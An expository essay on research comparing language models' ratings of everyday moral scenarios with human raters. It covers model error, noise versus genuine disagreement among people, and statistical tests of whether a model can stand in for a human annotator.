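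Averaging helped more than imitation. The average rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a formula built to imitate that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, went beyond formulas that imitate a person and discussed ones that simply give every factor equal weight. One of his cases was the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. People have to decide which factors should count in such a choice before any formula can help.

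Goldberg's result helps explain GPT-4.5's success, since his formulas and the model both benefit from leaving out what is peculiar to one person on one occasion. But the two studies used different standards of correctness. Goldberg scored his formulas against diagnoses that didn't depend on the 29 psychologists' ratings. If two psychologists disagreed about whether a patient was psychotic, at least one was wrong, and removing such differences could bring the ratings closer to the truth. Strimling and colleagues scored the models against the average of people's own ratings. If Dana would give kissing at the movies an 8 again tomorrow, her rating isn't a lapse, and leaving it out brings a prediction closer to the average without making the prediction more correct.

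Goldberg also quotes an older warning that a formula built from judges' ratings will reproduce any misconception they share about how much some piece of information matters.

### Errors that models share

The models in the 2025 study partly shared the same errors. The researchers measured how far each model was above or below the human average on each of the 555 scenarios, then correlated these differences for each pair of models. The correlations ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The table shows each model's distance from the human average on four of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 did worst.

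| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people who read "reading in church" thought of hymns and scripture, while the models treated it as a private activity that might disturb the service. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. The researchers propose that such errors may reflect a limit of learning from text alone. That seems too strong for reading in church, since GPT-5 also learned from text and erred in the opposite direction. Only GPT-4.5 made the error about waving.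 That error also shows that the comparison with a small crowd holds only on average, because the mean rating of six Americans would almost never be off by 4.7 points.

A small part of each correlation, about 0.1 by rough arithmetic, comes from chance in who rated the scenarios. All four models are compared with the same averages of about 40 ratings, so if the people who rated a scenario happened to be unusually strict, every model would seem too lenient.

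Shared errors limit the benefit of averaging several models' predictions. The four models have an average error of 0.78, and the correlations between their errors average 0.49. If their errors were independent, the average of their predictions would have an error of about 0.39. With the observed correlations, and assuming equally large errors with no constant offset, it would be about 0.61, only slightly better than GPT-4.5 alone. However many similar models were added, the error would not fall below about 0.55, which is the error of the average of eight or nine people. Adding more people can keep reducing the error, because the target is people's own average.

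Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, found a more severe case of this when they gave models headlines designed to bring out biases. Averaging the responses of several models could make biases worse, because the models were too alike. Weighting the responses differently from case to case worked better, and the researchers also recommend combining models with people, whose responses are more diverse. Newer models still share errors. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), all the open-source models rated situations as both more wrong and more socially appropriate than people did. Most of the closed models, though not Claude, gave ratings close to people's.

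### The result in newer models and other countries

Eriksson and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with individuals on a much larger scale. In their study, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each model predicted the average rating in each society, and the researchers scored each person against the average of the other respondents in the same society.

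| Model | Average error | People beaten, mean of 90 societies | Lowest society | Highest society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 82% | 17% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 58% | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 55% | 5% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 46% | 2% | 92% |

On average, these models still beat about half or more of the people, whereas models in the 2025 study beat almost everyone. GPT-5 was tested in both studies. It beat 99.1% of the Americans in the earlier one, but no more than 94% of the people in any society, including the United States, in the later one. The later survey used different scenarios and a shorter scale, and about 70% of its respondents were students, so the drop has several possible causes. The researchers also warn against ranking the models by these figures, because only some of the models reasoned before answering.

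Much of the models' error was in the same direction. Their predictions were too low on average, by between 0.19 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.64 for GPT-5.4. They also exaggerated the contrasts between scenarios, with predictions spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's average ratings. But they understated the differences between societies, predicting them to be less than half as large as the survey found. They were also poor at predicting which societies would be more accepting of a given behaviour, with a correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies of only 0.23 to 0.33 for the average scenario.

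Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest of those correlations, yet it beat the most individuals. Both results are possible because people within one society differ so much from each other. A model that gives nearly the same prediction for Algeria as for Saudi Arabia can be wrong about how the two differ and still be closer to each country's average than most Algerians or Saudis are.

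## How much of the difference between people is noise?

Models can match the average judgement more closely than most individuals do because individuals differ so much from one another. If those differences are mostly noise, a model's near-average judgements are free of other people's lapses, but if they are mostly disagreement, the model's judgements only leave out those people's opinions.

### The parts of a rating

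A person's rating of a case can be written as a sum of four parts:

$$x_{ijt} = c_i + s_j + p_{ij} + o_{ijt}$$

Here $c_i$ is the population's average rating of case *i*, and $s_j$ is how much harsher or more lenient person *j* generally is than average. $p_{ij}$ is that person's stable reaction to this particular case, and $o_{ijt}$ is the effect of anything peculiar to occasion *t*, such as tiredness or a misread word.

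Suppose the respondents to a large survey give the nurse who opened the letters an average rating of 5. One man who answered 2 might be 1 point harsher than average about everything and another 3 points harsher about this case because he cares a lot about privacy. He might also have been 1 point more lenient than usual that day because he was in a good mood, which gives 5 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 2. On an ordinary day he would answer 1.

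In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish three kinds of noise. Level noise is the spread in people's general severity, pattern noise is the spread in their reactions to particular cases, and occasion noise is one person's variation between occasions. They draw on a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges agreed unanimously on prison in only 3 cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Variances add, so the total standard deviation was $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 2.4^2}$, or about 3.4 years. If the sentences roughly followed a bell curve, two judges picked at random would differ by almost four years on average for the same defendant.

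Each judge sentenced each defendant only once, so the 2.4 years of pattern noise include occasion noise. A judge who was hard on one fraudster may always be hard on that kind of fraud, or may have been in a bad mood that day.

In a court, all of this variation is unwanted. But the man's stable reaction to the nurse may be his considered moral view. His general severity may also be sincere, or he may just use the scale differently from other people. The occasion part is the only part he wouldn't endorse.

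A single survey can't show how much of the difference between people is noise. In one invented village, half the people always rate the nurse 2 and the other half always rate her 8. In another, everyone answers 2 or 8 depending on the day. A survey of either village would give about half 2s and half 8s. If the researchers repeat the survey a week later, everyone in the first village repeats their answer, while about half the people in the second village switch.

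### Asking the same people again

With two rounds of ratings, researchers can correlate people's first ratings of a case with their second. If occasions are independent and equally noisy, this retest correlation is the share of the variation between people that is stable:

$$r_{\text{retest}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_o^2}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part of the rating. The correlation is 1 in the first village and 0 in the second.

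In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, somebody could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

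The retest correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 and averaged 0.66. About a third of the variation between people was therefore not stable. Roughly half of all ratings changed, by 1.9 points on average. About 14% crossed the midpoint, although 46% of the participants did not cross it on any of the six dilemmas.

People can also change their minds for good reasons, and those changes aren't noise. To test for this, the researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, which is hard to explain if they had thought it through and settled on a new view. Participants who reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma accounted for only about 17% of the changes. This evidence is indirect, because changing again doesn't have to mean changing back,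 but it suggests that most of the unstable third is noise.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people many more times. In the larger of their two studies, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, for 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the information shuffled. The researchers analysed the answers of the 52 people who gave at least 300.

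They measured stability as the share of the time a person made their more common choice. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who made 20 choices by tossing a coin would typically score about 59%. For the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, average stability was at least 99%. The table shows the other three pairs. Its last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the study's published averages and standard deviations.

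| Share choosing the more popular patient | Average stability | Chance that one person gives two different answers | Chance that two people give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 86.4% | 20% | 50% |
| 63% | 85.8% | 21% | 47% |
| 72% | 87.9% | 18% | 40% |

For a choice between two options, the third column divided by the fourth gives the share of the variation that is noise. This share is between 40% and 45%, somewhat higher than in the sacrificial dilemmas. In the first pair, the group split almost evenly even though most individuals were fairly consistent, so the split was mostly due to disagreement between people.

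The inconsistency seems to come from close decisions rather than carelessness. People were less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. They also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the most evenly divided pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the rest. Someone who thinks two patients have an equal claim may pick either one without having changed their mind.

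The direct retests are better evidence of individuality than another result from Boerstler and colleagues, which makes people look less consistent than they are. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and checked how often two models would choose the same patient. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, a gap the researchers find surprisingly small. But each model in the same-person comparison learned from only one session, while the models of different people learned from all of a person's sessions. Models with less data make more chance errors. When the researchers simulated a participant who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the single-session models agreed only 88.6% of the time.

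The cause of the changes is less clear in a larger study with a similar design. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some people gradually based their choices on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Tiredness would be a reason to trust their early answers, while working out what mattered would be a reason to trust the late ones, and the choices alone can't show which happened.

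### When a difference is an error

So far, noise has meant variation that a person wouldn't repeat. If there is a correct answer, noise and bias together make up the error. A standard way to combine them is the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the correct answer:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose a full inquiry establishes that a complaint deserves a seriousness rating of 6, and an official who has seen only the file rates it 3, 4 and 5 on three different days. His errors are −3, −2 and −1. Their squares average 4.67, of which 4 is squared bias and 0.67 is squared noise. Someone who rated the complaint 3 every time would have no noise but a squared error of 9. The same arithmetic applies to a model that always gives the same rating.

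When many people each rate a case once, the noise in this formula includes their differences in severity and their stable reactions as well as their lapses on that occasion. Whether all of these should count as noise depends on what the correct answer is. If the correct answer to "How wrong was it?" is the population average, a person who sincerely holds a minority view is in error by definition. If the standard is each person's own settled view, only the lapses are errors.

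### The best score anyone could get

Differences between people also limit how well a model can score. Researchers usually compare a model with the average of a limited number of raters, and another group of raters would have given a slightly different average. The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could be expected to get against such an imperfect average.

For correlations, the calculation starts from single-rater reliability, written *ρ*, which is the correlation between two randomly chosen people's ratings across the cases. It is also the share of the variation in one person's ratings that comes from the cases' population averages. Averaging *k* people leaves that share untouched and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of their average is therefore

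$$\rho_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how strongly the averages of two separate panels would correlate. For panels of ten raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.3, the correlation is 3/3.7, or 0.81. Someone who knew the population averages perfectly would have a correlation of √0.81, or 0.90, with one panel's average. A typical individual would reach only √0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.49.

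Suppose a model's correlation with the panel is 0.75. This looks mediocre compared with a perfect 1 and excellent compared with the individual's 0.49, but the best possible predictor would do clearly better than the model. The individual's figure rises from 0.49 to 0.61 if their own ratings are among the panel's ten, because they are then partly being compared with themselves. A fair test of whether a model does as well as one more human judge therefore has to exclude the individual's ratings from the panel.

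The term "noise ceiling" is misleading for value judgements, because the 0.7 of the variance that people don't share includes disagreement as well as noise. (Differences in general severity aren't included, since a correlation ignores constant offsets.) If 0.4 comes from stable reactions to particular cases and 0.3 from variation between occasions, someone who knew only the population averages could predict one person's ratings with a correlation of √0.3, or 0.55. Knowing that person's settled views could raise the correlation to √0.7, or 0.84. Adding raters hides the disagreement. With 100 raters, the ceiling for predicting the average rises to 0.99, although people disagree as much as before.

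Estimating noise in verdicts requires a different method from estimating it in ratings. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) presents one for 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters could blame the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. The method uses a hypothetical oracle that is given the share of the community that would reach each verdict on an anecdote, but not the votes people actually cast. The oracle always predicts the verdict with the largest share.

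Even this oracle is sometimes wrong. If 60% of a community blames the author, 40% blames the other party, and eight people vote, the minority view gets a majority of the votes about 17% of the time and ties about 23% of the time. Half of the anecdotes had eight votes or fewer, so such results must be common.

Nobody knows the true shares, so Lourie and colleagues estimated the oracle's score. They used all the anecdotes to estimate how divided opinion usually is. For each anecdote, they combined this with its votes to get a range of plausible shares, then averaged the oracle's score over that range. In simulations with a known oracle score, the estimate was off by less than 1% for data like the anecdotes and by up to about 3% when each item had only three votes.

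The researchers made the same estimate for a simpler task, in which crowdworkers chose the less ethical of two briefly described actions. In one pair, the actions were asking a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The scores in the table (macro F1) run from 0 to 1 and give rare verdicts as much weight as common ones.

| Score | Full anecdotes | Pairs of actions |
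|---|---|---|
| Estimated best possible | 0.707 | 0.846 |
| People | 0.490 | 0.804 |
| Best model of the time | 0.305 | 0.783 |

A model that scored 0.60 on the anecdotes would have beaten the human score but still fallen well short of the estimated maximum. Lourie and colleagues call human performance "misleadingly low" as a target on ambiguous tasks, because a person gives one verdict while the oracle is based on everybody's. On the pairs of actions, where people agree more, the human score is already close to the estimated maximum.

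The estimate treats votes as independent, which is doubtful on a forum where people can read earlier comments, although the researchers reduced this problem by counting only direct replies to the post. The estimate also doesn't separate noise from disagreement. If 60% of people firmly blame the author and 40% firmly don't, the oracle gets the same score as it would if each person blamed the author on 60% of days.

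### Separating inconsistent raters from opposed ones

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates stable opinions from noise by estimating how consistent each annotator is. It then compares a model's predictions with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a majority label.

A simplified calculation, much cruder than the researchers' method, shows how this can work. Suppose every annotator has a settled opinion on whether a comment is toxic but gives the opposite label 10% of the time. If a share *q* of them really consider it toxic, the share who label it toxic will be

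$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$$

If 30% of the labels are "toxic", *q* is 25%, so most of the dissent is real. If only 10% are "toxic", *q* is 0, and lapses alone can explain all the dissent.

The correction for noise lowered a model's ROC AUC for detecting toxic comments from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The score fell because the original metric left out annotators whom the majority outvoted, and no single prediction can match people with settled, opposing opinions. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the usual metrics greatly overstate performance on many such tasks.

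Gordon, Lam and colleagues object in *Jury Learning* (2022) that a majority vote overrides the labels of minority groups. They instead have developers specify a "jury", the people whose labels the model should follow, so that developers must decide openly whose opinions count.

### One answer or the whole spread

When researchers want one shared answer, such as whether a post breaks a written rule, differences between raters are mostly noise, and averaging or a majority vote is the right way to handle them. But if researchers want to know how opinion divides, combining the ratings into one answer removes the information they need. For a post that 60% of people find offensive, a model should output "offensive" for the first purpose and "60%" for the second.

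A model's confidence in a verdict can't be used to estimate how many people would agree with it. As Lourie and colleagues point out, an output of 0.5 could be a confident prediction that half of people will condemn an act, or a prediction that everyone will agree, with either verdict equally likely.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the spread of annotators' answers. The annotators judged whether posts were hate speech, identified emotions in posts, and chose the more helpful of two chatbot replies. None of these is a moral verdict, but the hate speech judgement comes close. The paper compares models of five sizes, trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. All the models date from early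 2025 or before.

They used two measures. One was the average gap between the predicted and actual share of annotators who gave a label, much like the gap Russo and colleagues measured. The other was the correlation between predicted and actual variance, which measures how well a model predicts where people will disagree.

On contested items, where between a third and half of the annotators were in the minority, models trained to reason came closer to the human split than ordinary chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. But the ordinary models did better in 70% of comparisons when asked to reason step by step, so reasoning isn't harmful in itself. The researchers suspect that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one right answer. In a small sample of outputs, the models trained to reason mostly discussed the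 annotation guidelines, as if everybody would apply them in the same way, while the ordinary models discussed how people's backgrounds might differ.

The way researchers ask also matters. On contested items, asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label worked better in 98% of comparisons than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. This is partly because the repeated prompt asked for the most likely label, which did little to encourage varied answers. Still, models may be able to predict how opinion divides better than their repeated answers suggest. Russo and colleagues counted repeated answers, so the gaps they found may understate how well those models could have predicted the division of opinion.

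The absolute results were poor. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average gap on contested items was between 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the task and the kind of reasoning. A program that always answered "50%" would never have been off by more than 0.17, because the researchers had selected items on which opinion was divided. The models did not have this information, so the comparison is a little unfair, but their predictions evidently did not reflect how contested these items were. On four of the five sets of contested items, much smaller language models trained on thousands of items that several people had labelled had smaller gaps than the best of the large models without examples.

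On randomly selected items, the correlation between predicted and actual variance averaged between about 0.1 and 0.4. That is low, but this measure also has a ceiling, because some items had only four or five annotators, and a group that small can easily agree by chance on something that divides the public. The researchers required at least two dissenters on each contested item to make carelessness a less likely explanation. Only a retest could show whether those dissenters would give the same labels again.

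## How can a test show that a model does as well as one more human judge?

A research team with three people labelling moral scenarios may want a fourth opinion, and a model costs far less than another person. To justify using the model, the team has to show that it labels scenarios about as well as a fourth person would. The model's score against the three people's majority verdict is not enough to show this.

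Suppose that on every scenario 70% of the public favour one verdict and 30% the other. A model that always gives the more popular verdict will match the majority of a random panel of three on 78% of the scenarios. The panel's members match that majority 79% of the time, but only because their votes help to decide it. A fourth person, who has no vote, would match it 61% of the time, so the model matches the panel much better than one more person would.

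Researchers can estimate the score one more judge would get without hiring anyone. In a leave-one-out comparison, they set aside one existing judge's labels, then score both that judge and the model against the remaining judges' labels.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. The test requires at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

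Imagine that Ruth, Ben, Carla and a model each label the same 100 actions "wrong" or "not wrong". The researchers leave out Ruth first. For each action, they work out what share of the other two people gave the same label as Ruth, and what share gave the same label as the model. Whoever has the larger share wins the action, and a tie counts as a win for both. (For ratings on a scale, the winner is whoever is closer to the other people's ratings.)

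Ruth and the model tie on most actions, because they often give the same label and because either label matches one of the other two judges when Ben and Carla disagree. Suppose that 80 of 100 actions are ties, the model does better on 8, and Ruth does better on 12. The model then does at least as well as Ruth on 88% of the actions, and Ruth does at least as well as the model on 92%, so her lead is 0.04.

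The researchers next subtract an allowance, written *ε*, because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.2 for experts. The model beats Ruth if her lead is reliably smaller than the allowance, which the researchers check with a t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is Ruth's lead, *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences, and *n* is the number of items. In the example, the denominator is about 0.045. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is −1.3. If Ruth's true lead were 0.1, chance would produce a result this good for the model about 9% of the time. This is above the usual limit of 5%, so the model doesn't beat her. With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is −3.6 and the corresponding probability is below 0.1%, so the model does beat her.

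The same labels therefore count as a loss for the model if Ruth is a crowdworker and a win if she is an expert, even though she did better than the model in both cases.

The researchers repeat the comparison with Ben left out, and then Carla. Running three tests makes a false win more likely, so the limit has to be stricter than 5%. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps false wins to an expected 5% of all wins even when the tests are related, as these are. With three people, the model beats all of them if the largest of the three probabilities is at most 2.7%. Otherwise, it beats two if the second smallest is at most 1.8%, or one if the smallest is at most 0.9%. The model passes overall if it beats at least half of the people, which here means at least two.

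### What a pass means

The researchers tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompting method. None of the datasets asked whether an act was right or wrong. In the closest one, experts answered ten questions about how well chatbots' replies supported queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed on this dataset as a whole, but an overall pass can hide failures on parts of a judgement. On individual questions, every model passed on sensitivity, and every model failed on four of the other nine, which often needed more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context.

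The allowance affects the result at least as much as the choice of model does. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with allowances above 0.3, and nearly all failed with allowances below 0.05. A pass at 0.2 means that the model is good enough considering its price, not that it judges as well as an expert. But failing with a small allowance doesn't prove that the model is worse. In simulations where the model made errors exactly as often as the people, it passed with an allowance of 0.2 on fewer than 50 items but failed with allowances below 0.1, because showing that two equal judges are nearly equal takes a lot of data.

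Calderon and colleagues also propose a score for ranking models, the average advantage probability. This is how often the model does at least as well as the person left out, averaged over the people. Against Ruth alone it would be 0.88, but 0.80 of that comes from ties, so the model would do better than her only 8% of the time.

They also prove that a judge would get a perfect score of 1 by always giving the majority's label or, if the answers are ratings, the mean. For labels, this is because when the person left out disagrees with the majority, the majority's label matches more of the remaining people than that person's label does. When the person agrees with the majority, the two are tied. The ideal judge in this test therefore never has a view of its own, and a model can approach that ideal by leaving out what is peculiar to any one person, which is how GPT-4.5 beat 555 Americans at matching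 their average.

### Swapping one label

The alternative annotator test follows particular people through many items. This is a problem for crowdwork, where each person may label only a few items, and for datasets that don't record who gave which label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, offer a test that avoids the problem by measuring how well a panel agrees, with and without the model. Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

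$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

The researchers first draw items at random from the dataset, allowing the same item to be drawn more than once. For each drawn item, they pick a panel of three human labels at random, then make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the model's label. They calculate the agreement of the all-human panels, $R_h$, and of the mixed panels, $R_m$, and repeat the whole process a few hundred times. This method, called a bootstrap, uses repeated draws from one dataset to estimate how much a result would vary between datasets.

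The model may lower agreement a little. For panels of three, the margin is

$$\varepsilon = c\,(1-R_h)$$

with *c* set to 0.1, so the limit is a 10% increase in human disagreement. (For larger panels the margin shrinks, since one label out of ten matters less than one out of three.) If people's agreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.06. A fall to 0.36 is within it, with 0.02 to spare. But the model passes only if at least 95% of the repeated draws also end up above the limit. If the result typically varies by 0.01 from draw to draw, the lower bound is about 0.004 and the model passes. If it varies by 0.02, the lower bound is about −0.013 and the model fails with the same average.

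Allowing the panel's disagreement to rise by 10% lets the model disagree with people by a little more than that, because the model belongs to only two of the three pairs in a panel of three. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, it can disagree with them 15% more often than they disagree with each other before the panel reaches the 10% limit. For example, if two people label 30% of the items differently, the model and a person could differ on up to 34.5%.

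Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Because not every model can handle every kind of input, this gave 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. With the default prompt, in which the model reasons before answering, models passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the prompting method that worked best for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). The higher figure somewhat overstates the models' performance, because picking the best of up to five methods on the items that decide the test gives a model up to five attempts at passing.

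The results depended more on the task than on the prompt. Every model passed the test when inferring a restaurant's star rating from a review. None passed when rating how lonely the writer of a text was, a task on which people's agreement was 0.90.

One of the datasets comes from Scruples, the collection of forum verdicts on who was in the wrong. Agreement among three people was 0.38. Replacing one of them with a Gemini model raised it to between 0.43 and 0.45. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, it was 0.39 and 0.35 respectively. The six smaller open models reduced it to between 0.08 and 0.27, below the limit of about 0.32. Panel agreement with Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.45, which by rough arithmetic implies that the model's agreement with a random commenter was just under 0.5, compared with 0.38 between two commenters. But Scruples has been public since 2020, so the newer models may have seen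 some of these anecdotes and their verdicts in training.

One dataset, a set of small photographs with known contents, let Omar and colleagues check whether higher agreement means better judgement. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompting method they ran, nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where there is a correct answer and people's errors are mostly noise, but the test can't be checked this way on moral verdicts.

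### "No worse" and "equivalent"

Both tests so far are non-inferiority tests, which allow the model to be worse than a person by no more than a set margin. A model that increases agreement passes easily. The Statistical Turing Test, which other researchers published in 2025, is stricter. As Omar and colleagues describe it, the model replaces each person in turn and passes only if agreement within the mixed panels is equivalent to agreement within the all-human panel. A model therefore fails if it raises or lowers agreement too much.

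An invented set of scenarios shows the difference between the two rules. In every scenario, 80% of people give one verdict and 20% the other, and "wrong" is the popular verdict in half of them. Three random people have an agreement of 0.36, so the margin is 0.064. The table shows what happens when each of three models in turn replaces one of the three people, assuming enough scenarios to make chance unimportant. For simplicity, both rules use the same margin.

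| Model | Agreement of mixed panel | No worse than a person | Equivalent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the popular verdict 80% of the time | 0.36 | Yes | Yes |
| Always gives the popular verdict | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Always gives the unpopular verdict | −0.28 | No | No |

The right rule for the second model depends on whether the dissenting verdicts are noise or disagreement. If they are noise, the second model is what the researchers need. If the same fifth of people dissent every time, the model leaves out their views, and any one of them would fail the test as badly as the third model does. In these tests, "one more human judge" therefore means one more typical judge.

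Omar and colleagues confirmed this with simulated annotators in two groups, each with its own correct answers. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, even when they made somewhat more errors than the people did, while models that followed a much smaller group rarely passed, even when they made fewer errors. The researchers say they designed the test for projects that need one label per item, and they suggest running it separately within each group for other projects.

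Omar and colleagues tried that on ratings from 123 people of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when everyone's ratings were pooled. When a model had to pass in each of 13 overlapping groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B, one of Google's smaller models, did. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, who agreed with one another more than any other group did. That may reflect a real difference in views, but the evidence is weak. The failures were narrow, and a model that has to pass 13 tests is more likely to fail one by chance. In eight of the groups, people's agreement was also below 0.2, the minimum they recommend for using their test.

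Requiring equivalence protects the spread of opinion better, but it needs far more data. In the researchers' simulations of their equivalence version, a model exactly as error-prone as the people passed in only 7% of runs with 100 items and 52% with 300. A model that fails such a test may be better than people, worse, or the same. Equivalent agreement also doesn't guarantee similar views. The first model in the table would still pass if it dissented on a random fifth of the scenarios.

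### The same answer every time

A model can also benefit from low variance by simply giving the same answer every time. Calderon and colleagues found an example in a dataset of news summaries, where experts rated each summary's consistency with its article. The experts' majority rating was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the summaries. A model that always answered 5, without reading the summaries, would tie with the person left out on most items and pass the test.

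Mistral-v3, one of the weaker models in the study, came close to doing that. It was the only model whose ratings were as lopsided as the experts', and its advantage probability was 0.87, while the others' were around 0.45. Yet its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' across all four qualities they rated. The same thing could happen with moral labels, since most everyday actions are fine and a model that always answers "fine" will seldom give an answer that no human judge gave.

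Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. Correcting for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does, also helps a lot. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that always gave the most common label passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when people hardly agreed at all. But neither remedy affects a model that reads every case and gives the majority's verdict on it, like the second model in the table.

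### Estimating a true label

Skorski and Landowska had raters mark whether a text expressed each of the five themes of moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. The themes are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They then estimated the true labels with a version of the Dawid-Skene model, a standard way to combine labels from people of unknown reliability, and scored both people and language models against that estimate. The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of people.

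The method assumes that every text has one true label, which nobody sees. Each rater has their own error rates, namely how often they miss a theme that is there and how often they mark one that isn't. The computer estimates the error rates and the true labels together. Raters whose labels usually fit the probable truth get more weight, and their weight in turn shifts the probable truth. For text *i*, the probability that the true label is *k* is proportional to

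$$\pi_k \prod_{j} \theta_{jk}(y_{ij})$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of all texts whose true label is *k*, and $\theta_{jk}(y_{ij})$ is how likely rater *j* would be to give the label they gave if *k* were true.

This method improves on a majority vote because one careful coder can outweigh two careless ones, and a text on which coders split gets a probability instead of a forced yes or no. It also let the researchers separate missed themes from themes marked in error. By this estimate, people missed an average of 52.7% of the themes that were present, and the models missed 19.4%. When a theme was absent, people marked it as present 10.1% of the time, and the models did so 16.1% of the time.

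The models' high ranks depend partly on how the researchers combined those errors. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to a rater's success on texts with the theme and on texts without it, however rare the theme is. If 100 of 1,000 texts expressed sanctity, a person with the average error rates would miss 53 of them and wrongly mark 91 others, making 144 errors. A model with the average error rates would miss 19 and wrongly mark 145, making 164. The person would get more texts right, although the model has the higher balanced accuracy (82% to 69%). The model would make fewer errors in total only if the theme appeared in more than about 15% of texts. Balanced accuracy is a reasonable choice for someone who most wants to avoid missing rare themes, but other measures can be reasonable too.

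### Who decides the inferred truth?

Skorski and Landowska ran the estimation once for each model, adding the model as one more rater. They then scored the model against an estimated truth that its own labels had helped to determine. The people's labels had also helped to determine it, but each model labelled every text, while most people labelled only a few.

The effect can be large when texts have few human labels. If 30% of texts express care, and one person with the average error rates marks a text as not expressing it, the probability that the text does express care is 20%. If a model with the average error rates then marks the text as expressing care, the probability rises to 56%, and the text counts mostly as a case that the model got right and the person missed.

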